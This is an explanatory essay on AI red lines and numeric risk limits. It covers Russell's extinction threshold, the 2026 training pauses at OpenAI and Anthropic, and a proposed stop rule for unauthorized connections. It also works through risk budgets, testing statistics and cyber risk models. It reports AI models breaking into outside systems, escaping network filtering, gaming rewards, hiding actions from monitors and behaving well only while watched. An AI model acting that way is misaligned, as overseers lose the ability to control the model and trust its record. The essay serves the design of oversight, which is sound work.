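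Russell wants developers to prove that a model complies before they release it, much as a building has to pass inspection before it opens. He and his colleagues called formal mathematical proof the gold standard but also allowed for a safety case. They wanted further safeguards, such as automatic shutdown, in case the argument for safety was wrong.

No one can yet give a mathematical proof of this kind for a large language model. If regulators insisted on one, Russell's red lines would in practice ban the release of such models. He may accept that. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a talk, reports his view that current methods of building AI may not be able to provide the guarantees people need. But he doesn't ask for zero risk. He suggested that it might be acceptable for an AI to impersonate a human once a month, and for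 the risk of extinction to be one in 100 million per year.

None of the three proposals simply bans extinction. Each aims at something that would come earlier.

| Proposal | What it would ban | What an inspector could see before a catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call for red lines | Uses and behaviours, still to be chosen | Depends on the line |
| Superintelligence statement | An activity, defined by its result | The training run, but not what it will produce |
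| Russell's red lines | Behaviours, and release without proof | Test results, or a missing proof |

### What stopped, and who decided

In 2026, AI agents from several laboratories accessed outside computer systems without permission, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. Breaking into computer systems is on Russell's list. These agents were being tested or trained at the time, so a check before release would often have come too late. A ban on such behaviour must also cover work inside the laboratory.

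OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. The table shows whether a rule written in advance required each stop.

| What stopped | For how long | Written rule? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: parts of the development of its Astra model | From 7 August, with safeguards judged sufficient for release by 1 September | Yes |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | None cited |
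| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | None cited |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Apparently not |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | None cited |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August | None cited |

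The clearest case of a written rule is the slowdown of Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires it to halt development of a model with "Critical" hacking ability until it has specified standards for safeguards and security. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have that ability. It would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI deserves credit for acting before it was sure. But some Astra work continued under the new standards, and OpenAI both wrote those standards and judged whether it had met them.

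OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks because it wanted time to meet its standards for monitoring, alignment and security. The company cited no absolute rule for the pause and did not name the people who made the decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the largest run had restarted under new requirements, though the company was still holding back some smaller experiments.

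As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic's pause was also discretionary. According to GovAI, the company's policy commits it to describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring once the models could carry out serious sabotage. This commitment doesn't require it to stop. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) paraphrased Anthropic as claiming that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which disclosed twelve days later that the company had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, for several weeks.

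Anthropic had also acted earlier in the year, before the incidents came to light. In February it discarded three days of training on a model that had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair. Managers who understand a problem can act before any rule requires it, and a list of triggers drawn up a year earlier might have missed these problems. But outsiders learned of the decisions months later, and they would have had no commitment to enforce if Anthropic's managers had chosen to continue.

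### A stop rule on 20 September

By September OpenAI had a rule for stopping a single run. When its monitors raise a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

On 20 September a model in training used a gap in the network's filtering to question an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half more hours. Staff had expected it to stop automatically, and there was confusion when it didn't. If the 30-minute rule applied to the alert, the run went on for about two hours too long.

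OpenAI then went much further than the rule required by pausing reinforcement learning and internal use of all its frontier models. Before restarting, it had AI agents look for ways out of its research systems. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI now intends to train its frontier models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards.

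Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

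### The July dispute over OpenAI's own line

The rule that slowed Astra had already caused an argument in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two other models had broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that several critics thought those models were already at the Critical level. If so, OpenAI should have halted their development. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported the critics' view, because the models had worked alone for a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws.

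Johnson also saw how OpenAI could disagree. Under the framework, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. The models had exploited some flaws, but perhaps not the most severe kind. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets when given only a general goal. This second test seems closer to what happened, but someone still has to decide whether the strategy was new and the target well defended.

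OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models were Critical, and promised a technical report after its review. On 1 September it called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, which implies that it hadn't given the July models that classification.

The organizers of the red-lines call cite this halt clause as a sign that companies have begun to implement red lines. In July the clause couldn't settle whether OpenAI had to stop, because it depended on OpenAI's own judgement of a model's abilities. If the trigger had been the break-in, there would have been much less to argue about.

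### From "no loss of control" to one connection

If a developer's board writes, "We have zero tolerance for loss of control," a researcher watching a training run can't tell from this when to stop it. The board can turn the sentence into a rule she can use.

1. **Choose an earlier event.** A model that was escaping its developer's control would probably have to contact a computer outside its training environment, and network equipment can record that.
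2. **Define the event so that nobody has to judge how serious it is.** Any traffic to an address that isn't on an approved list counts, even a single question to a chatbot.
3. **Fix the response.** The run stops at once, and staff keep the logs and a copy of the model. Nobody has to show that the model was trying to escape.
4. **Decide who may restart the run.** She works outside the project and gains nothing if it finishes on time. She signs a statement that she knows how the connection happened, that the repair works and that other runs don't have the same gap.

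The board's sentence becomes, "No training run with tools continues after an unauthorized outside connection until a named person outside the project signs." Here, "tools" means programs the model can operate, such as a web browser.

An auditor can check this rule by comparing the network log with the time the run stopped and the date of the signature. The rule allows no cases, like a bank indicator that turns red at the first bribe, but staff can follow it because it specifies what to do when a case occurs.

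Under this rule, the run on 20 September should have stopped when monitors detected the connection, without a debate about whether the alert was real. But the automatic stop OpenAI expected failed, so the developer would also need a second, independent way to cut off the run, much as aviation rules require that no single failure be catastrophic. OpenAI has since added two independent layers of blocks, either of which would have prevented that particular access.

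The signature matters because people under pressure can explain away a correct warning. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed flagged training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### Costs of the stop rule

Suppose the developer runs 1,000 jobs a day and its monitor wrongly stops one in 500. That is two false alarms a day, or about 180 in three months. If one real escape happens in that time, the person who signs off on restarts will see it among those 180 false alarms and may no longer be reading the reports closely. Stops are also expensive. If the largest run uses $60,000 of computing power an hour, a six-hour stop costs $360,000. A real incident can cost far more. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate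 the July break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

A stricter monitor would catch more escapes but also interrupt more ordinary work. OpenAI warns Astra's users that its checks may stop legitimate tasks, including some that don't seem related to cybersecurity.

The rule also gives people a reason to hide incidents. A team that expects to lose a week over one stray connection may call it authorized, or add the address to the approved list afterwards. So the project team shouldn't control the list or the logs, and the developer should punish staff for concealing a connection, not for reporting one.

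Models, too, may learn to hide incidents instead of giving up the forbidden behaviour if training rewards them for avoiding alarms. Anthropic modified its training monitor to reduce this risk. METR and Redwood found a weakness at OpenAI that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. An empty log may therefore mean either that no incident occurred or that the monitor missed one, as Westpac's checks missed its overdue reports. The developer can check the alarm by planting a test connection from time to time.

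Some harms would never trigger the rule. A model can explain how to make a pathogen just by answering a user, with no unauthorized connection. A model that behaves well only while watched could get through training without triggering an alarm and cause harm after release, when it has permission to use the internet. If OpenAI's new barriers work, its training runs should rarely trigger such an alarm, but that won't show how its models will behave once customers connect them to the outside world. The board would need other rules for these dangers, and for some of them nobody has yet found an earlier event to watch for.

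## One in 100 million a year: working a numeric limit through an AI developer

A developer could follow a stop rule perfectly and still not know how much risk of extinction remained. Stuart Russell has proposed limiting that risk to one in 100 million a year. To use his figure, a developer would have to turn it into limits on things its staff can count, as insurers and aircraft makers do with their own risk limits.

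### Where the figure comes from

Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, quotes Russell's argument that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

The nuclear figure is much stricter than the American limit for core damage, which is one in 10,000 per reactor-year. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell used one in a million for the same comparison. Russell treats extinction as 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown. Applying that factor to the American limit would give an extinction limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million a year.

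The step from a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a meltdown to a one-in-100-million chance of extinction looks small, given that nobody died of acute radiation sickness at Fukushima and extinction would kill eight billion people. But a nuclear limit applies to each reactor, while Russell's presumably covers all AI. If each of the world's 400 or so power reactors had a one-in-ten-million chance of a meltdown each year, one would melt down about every 25,000 years. Russell's limit for extinction is 4,000 times stricter than that.

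Russell gave a second reason in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the risk from AI should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids. This is close to the "asteroid test" from the collider debate and has the same weakness. Kent's estimate of the asteroid risk, one in a billion a year, would also support only the strict end of Russell's range.

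Russell described one in 100 million as roughly what the human race would accept as reasonable. He cited no poll or public consultation, though he may be right. NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that he has asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, so his number is best read as an opening proposal.

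### Yearly limits and undated odds

Russell told Whitworth that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". He was comparing his limit with the odds that technology executives have given for an AI catastrophe, such as 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai and 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell mentions odds as high as 50%.

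The executives' odds, as Russell quotes them, have no time span, but his limit is for one year, so the two can't be compared directly. Converting the odds into a yearly rate requires assuming how long the danger lasts.

| Total odds | If spread over 10 years | If spread over 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.05% a year, about a million times the limit | 0.105% a year, about 100,000 times the limit |
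| 25% | 2.8% a year, about 2.8 million times the limit | 0.29% a year, about 290,000 times the limit |

Russell's ratio fits a risk of about 0.1% a year, or 10% spread evenly over a century. Comparing the 10% directly with his limits would have given a ratio between 10 million and 100 million. The risk may also not be spread evenly. If most of the danger comes when developers first build systems more capable than people, nearly all of the risk could fall in a single year.

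Correcting the comparison doesn't help the developers much, because a 10% risk would have to be spread over about 10.5 million years to meet a limit of one in 100 million a year. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes the same point without a yearly rate. It has a hypothetical in which Boeing's head of safety tells passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe.

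Executives' guesses are weak evidence, but some surveys did ask about a fixed period. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, debated AI experts for months, and their final estimates differed widely. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers, though its question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

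| Group | Median estimate | Average per year | Compared with Russell's limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | 5,000 times higher |
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 39,000 times higher |
| AI researchers in the survey | 5% within 100 years | 1 in 1,900 | 51,000 times higher |

Some researchers gave very high figures, which raised their group's mean to about 14%, nearly three times its median. Both exercises are several years old, and people may have changed their minds since the break-ins of 2026. But even the superforecasters, the least worried of the three groups, gave a median thousands of times higher than Russell's limit. Anyone who accepts both that median and the limit has to conclude that AI development is unacceptable as it stands.

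### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to calculate the danger themselves. He told reporters, "It’s not enough to say ‘we feel good about it’", according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He hopes that if several companies agreed on a method and published their results, governments would feel pressure to act.

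In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which Tegmark co-wrote, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) want to know the probability that people lose control of an artificial superintelligence, which they call the Compton constant. They quote Arthur Compton's estimate for the atomic bomb as below three in 100,000, ten times the figure in the 1959 article about him.

The constant covers one attempt at control, such as one occasion on which trusted AI systems oversee the training of a stronger one. If such occasions come at regular intervals of length τ, each with a probability p of permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after time t is

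P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

This gives a half-life, the time after which the chance of having kept control falls to 50%. If p is 1% and the occasions come every six months, the half-life is about 34 years. If they come every month, it is less than six years. So if a company trained new models more often, the danger would grow even if the company reported the same p every year.

Under Russell's limit, with one occasion a month, p would have to be below about one in 1.2 billion if losing control always led to extinction. It could be higher if people often survived a loss of control. The Compton constant doesn't include the probability that losing control leads to extinction, so a board can't compare it directly with a limit on extinction.

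Nobody yet has a good way to calculate the constant. Engels and colleagues had weaker language models try to catch stronger ones in four games. At one fixed gap in ability, they calculated that oversight's success rate would range from 9.4% in a game about an AI escaping its developer to 51.7% in a debating game. A company that could choose the game could therefore influence its constant. They warn that the games are simplified and that they prompted the models to act deceptively. Tegmark's estimate of the danger, 90%, is close to the failure rate in the escape game. Amodei has said 10% to 20%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the probability negligible.

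### Eight billion deaths on curves drawn for chemical plants

A board could start from the limits that regulators already apply to large accidents instead of reasoning from meltdowns. The last two regulatory figures in this table are extrapolations that neither government has endorsed. Kent's figure is his own extension of a British rule for radioactive waste.

| Starting point | Highest yearly chance of extinction |
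| --- | --- |
| HSE's limit on an individual's risk | 1 in 10,000 |
| Russell's proposal | 1 in 100 million |
| Kent's proposal for colliders | 1 in 10^15 |
| HSE's 50-death limit, reduced in proportion to deaths | 1.25 × 10^-12, or 1 in 800 billion |
| Dutch curve, extended to 8 billion deaths | 1.6 × 10^-23 |

HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 people as intolerable if it is above one in 5,000 a year. Extinction would kill eight billion people, 160 million times as many, and dividing HSE's limit by 160 million gives 1.25 × 10^-12 a year. The Dutch formula divides 10^-3 by the square of the number of deaths, which gives a limit for extinction of about 1.6 × 10^-23 a year.

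The Dutch limit is 500 times stricter than HSE's at 50 deaths and 80 billion times stricter at eight billion. Most of that larger gap comes from the choice between dividing by the number of deaths and dividing by its square. The choice makes a modest difference for a chemical plant, where officials can see whether the result is sensible. For extinction, dividing by the square produces a limit of once in about five trillion times the present age of the universe, which no evidence could support.

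The highest and lowest figures in the table differ by a factor of more than a billion billion. People disagree about how much worse it is to lose everyone at once and whether to count the people who would otherwise have been born, so better engineering can't narrow the range. A developer that picked Russell's figure would be taking a moral position on both questions.

### A budget for ten developers

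Suppose a regulator nevertheless adopts a limit of one in 100 million a year and wants to give each developer a share, much as aviation engineers divided their accident allowance among 100 failure conditions. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar "risk budget" for AI that limits the risk from each component of a system. The figures below are only an illustration.

1. The world's limit is 10^-8 a year. Ten developers share it equally, so each gets 10^-9.
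2. Each developer divides its share among four pathways: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Each pathway gets 2.5 × 10^-10.
3. For loss of control, the developer decides to count serious breaches, in which a model copies itself to outside computers and keeps running there. It assumes that one breach in 10,000 would end in extinction.
4. Dividing 2.5 × 10^-10 by one in 10,000 gives 2.5 × 10^-6. The developer may have no more than 2.5 serious breaches in a million years, or one in 400,000 years.

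The equal shares are already questionable. A cyberattack seems much less likely than an engineered pandemic to kill everyone, so a sensible regulator might give cyberattacks a smaller allowance. If an eleventh company began building frontier models, the other ten would each have to give up about 9% of their share, and no company has the authority to make the others do so.

The third step matters far more, because everything depends on the one in 10,000.

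| Chance that a serious breach ends in extinction | Breaches allowed per developer |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | One in 40 million years |
| 1 in 10,000 | One in 400,000 years |
| 1 in a million | One in 4,000 years |
| 1 in a billion | One every four years |

Under the first assumption, the developer would have to close unless it could make a breach practically impossible, while under the last it could have a breach every four years and stay within the same limit on extinction. Nobody can measure which assumption is right. If ten breaches happened and humanity survived them all, a statistician could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one breach in four ends in extinction. Even that estimate would apply to the next breach only if it resembled the last ten, and the next model will probably be more capable.

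The calculation itself may also be wrong. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a serious flaw, and the yearly chance of extinction would be 1% if it did. That possibility alone would add a risk of one in 100 million a year, which is the limit for the whole world, and leave no share for any developer.

*CENTRY* defines AI risk as the expected amount of harm, so the budget could also be presented as expected deaths. A one-in-100-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 80 expected deaths a year, or eight per developer. Those figures are easier to compare with the toll from other industries. But presenting the budget this way equates a tiny chance of extinction with one or two bad bus crashes every year, and many people would reject that comparison for the same reason the Dutch squared the number of deaths.

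### The rule of three

A developer that accepted the budget would have to show that it was staying within the budget. The simplest evidence is a run of trials without a failure, and the arithmetic is the same as for years without a catastrophe. After about 3/p trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, because at a rate of p the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)^(3/p), is about 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

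To show that its rate of serious breaches is below 2.5 per million years, the developer would need 1.2 million years without one. Five years without a serious breach would support only the claim that the yearly rate is below about 45%.

Engineers in other industries get around this by testing parts separately. Suppose the developer's agents carry out a million risky tasks a year. To stay within the budget, the chance of a serious breach must be at most 2.5 in a trillion per task, and testing that directly would take 1.2 trillion clean trials. But if three independent safeguards must all fail for a breach to happen, each can fail about once in 7,400 tasks. The developer could demonstrate that with around 22,000 clean trials per safeguard, which could be automated and finished in days.

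This greatly reduces the testing needed, but only if the safeguards are independent. Suppose one trick defeats all three, and a model comes across it once in a million tasks. The developer would then have about one serious breach a year, 400,000 times its allowance, and its 66,000 successful tests would probably not have revealed the trick. To rule out every such trick by testing, the developer would again need 1.2 trillion trials.

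The trials also have to resemble real use, and a model may behave differently during a test. Another difficulty, which Stellar Moments attributes to Russell, is that malicious users look for weaknesses, whereas earthquakes happen at random. The 22,000 failed prompts would do little to deter an attacker who needs only one that works.

Russell concludes that nobody can yet quantify the risk from large language models, but he still wants the limit. Companies say they don't know how to comply with any requirement on risk, and he replies that nobody would accept this excuse from the makers of aircraft or medicines. He compares the companies to an airline industry that bred giant birds to carry passengers and then asked regulators to excuse the birds for eating some of them. In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), he argues that the companies chose a kind of technology about which nobody can make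 high-confidence safety statements, so they are responsible for solving the problem.

That argument is strong if the alternative to a limit is to let developers release whatever they like. It also means the exact number hardly matters for now, because a developer that can't show a risk below one in 1,000 a year can't show one below one in 100 million either. Both limits would keep its models off the market. People who think AI will soon save many lives will object to that, and Russell's number doesn't account for any benefits.

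### A risk model for cyberattacks

Researchers have made more progress with harms that have already happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, describes risk modeling in two steps. Analysts first write out plausible chains of events from a model's capability to the eventual damage, then give each link a probability and a range of possible consequences.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models the risk from criminals who use AI to attack computer systems. It first estimates how much damage each of a set of attack scenarios would do without AI. It then uses scores on two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, as key risk indicators. Human experts and language models estimate how a given score would change each factor in a scenario, such as the number of attacks or their chance of success.

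This simplified version uses invented figures. Without AI, 1,000 criminal groups each make five attacks a year, and 10% of the attacks succeed. Each success does $200,000 of damage, for a total of $100 million a year. With AI, 1,200 groups each make six attacks a year, 12% succeed, and each success does $220,000 of damage. The total nearly doubles to about $190 million, although no single factor grows by more than 20%.

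Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the four estimates could be twice or half the true value, the total could be 16 times too high or too low. The researchers therefore use a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which quantities depend on which others. A computer repeatedly draws a value for every factor from the range the estimators consider plausible and calculates the harm each time, producing a range of possible totals. The researchers also examine how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty, so others can see which estimate most needs better data.

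Experts can check how many ransomware attacks happened last year, but they still have to guess how many will happen because a model's test score rose from 40% to 50%. Using language models as estimators speeds up the process but doesn't supply the missing facts. The study does compare the models' estimates with those of human experts.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applied the same general method to cyberattacks and biological weapons, in an attempt to derive limits that could replace the different thresholds AI companies use. It found too little evidence to support a number for biological weapons, because there have been very few biological attacks, compared with thousands of cyberattacks. Extinction has no past cases, so an analyst would have to guess both the baseline risk and the change from it.

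### Setting the tests by the number

Koessler and colleagues want developers to use such models when they choose capability thresholds. Developers would use the model to find the capability at which the risk would exceed their stated limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. After that, staff would mainly test for that capability.

In the cyber example, suppose a regulator allows a new AI model to add $50 million a year to expected damage. The risk model might give these results, which are also invented.

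| Score on the hacking test | Added damage, central estimate | Added damage, high estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | $8 million | $25 million |
| 30% | $20 million | $60 million |
| 40% | $50 million | $150 million |

If the developer uses the central estimate, it needs stronger safeguards once a model scores 40%. If it uses the high estimate, the threshold is somewhere between 20% and 30%. Either way, the tester only has to know the score. Choosing between the two columns means deciding how cautious to be, and the people who set the limit should do that before they see the new model's result.

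Koessler and colleagues want the risk number to inform these thresholds without determining them, and they accept much of the case against relying on it. Estimates are unreliable, and a company has an incentive to produce low ones. A manager under pressure to release a model could probably find an analyst willing to halve a risk estimate, but would have more trouble halving a test score. They argue that stating a number still makes it harder for a company to decide what risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate, and helps it spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers. It also lets the company switch to a cheaper safeguard that reduces risk by the same amount without rewriting its limit.

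SaferAI's method also turns a tolerance into tests, by pairing each risk level with a required level of protection. It tracks the protection with key control indicators. Ziosi and colleagues note that the method adapts practices from nuclear power and aviation. The following pairs are an invented example for loss of control.

| Attempts to break out that succeed with monitoring off | Planted breakouts the monitors must stop | Clean trials needed to show it |
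| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1% | 90% | About 30 |
| 1% to 10% | 99% | About 300 |
| Over 10% | 99.9% | About 3,000 |

In every row, the chance that an attempt succeeds and gets past the monitors is at most one in 1,000. A more capable model needs better monitoring, and staff can use the rule of three to calculate how much testing that takes. An outside auditor could repeat the tests.

But nobody derived the one-in-1,000 figure from a limit on extinction. To do that, the developer would need to know how often its models will try to break out and how often a successful breakout would kill everyone, which again requires a probability that nobody can measure. If a developer chooses one in 1,000 mainly because 3,000 trials are practical to run, it should say so, because readers could otherwise mistake a convenient test for evidence that the risk is tolerable.

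Koessler and colleagues expect decisions to depend more directly on risk numbers if estimates become more reliable. Estimates for cyberattacks could improve fairly soon, since the risk models can be checked against new attacks each year. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to choose the numbers, but encourage companies to start experimenting now.
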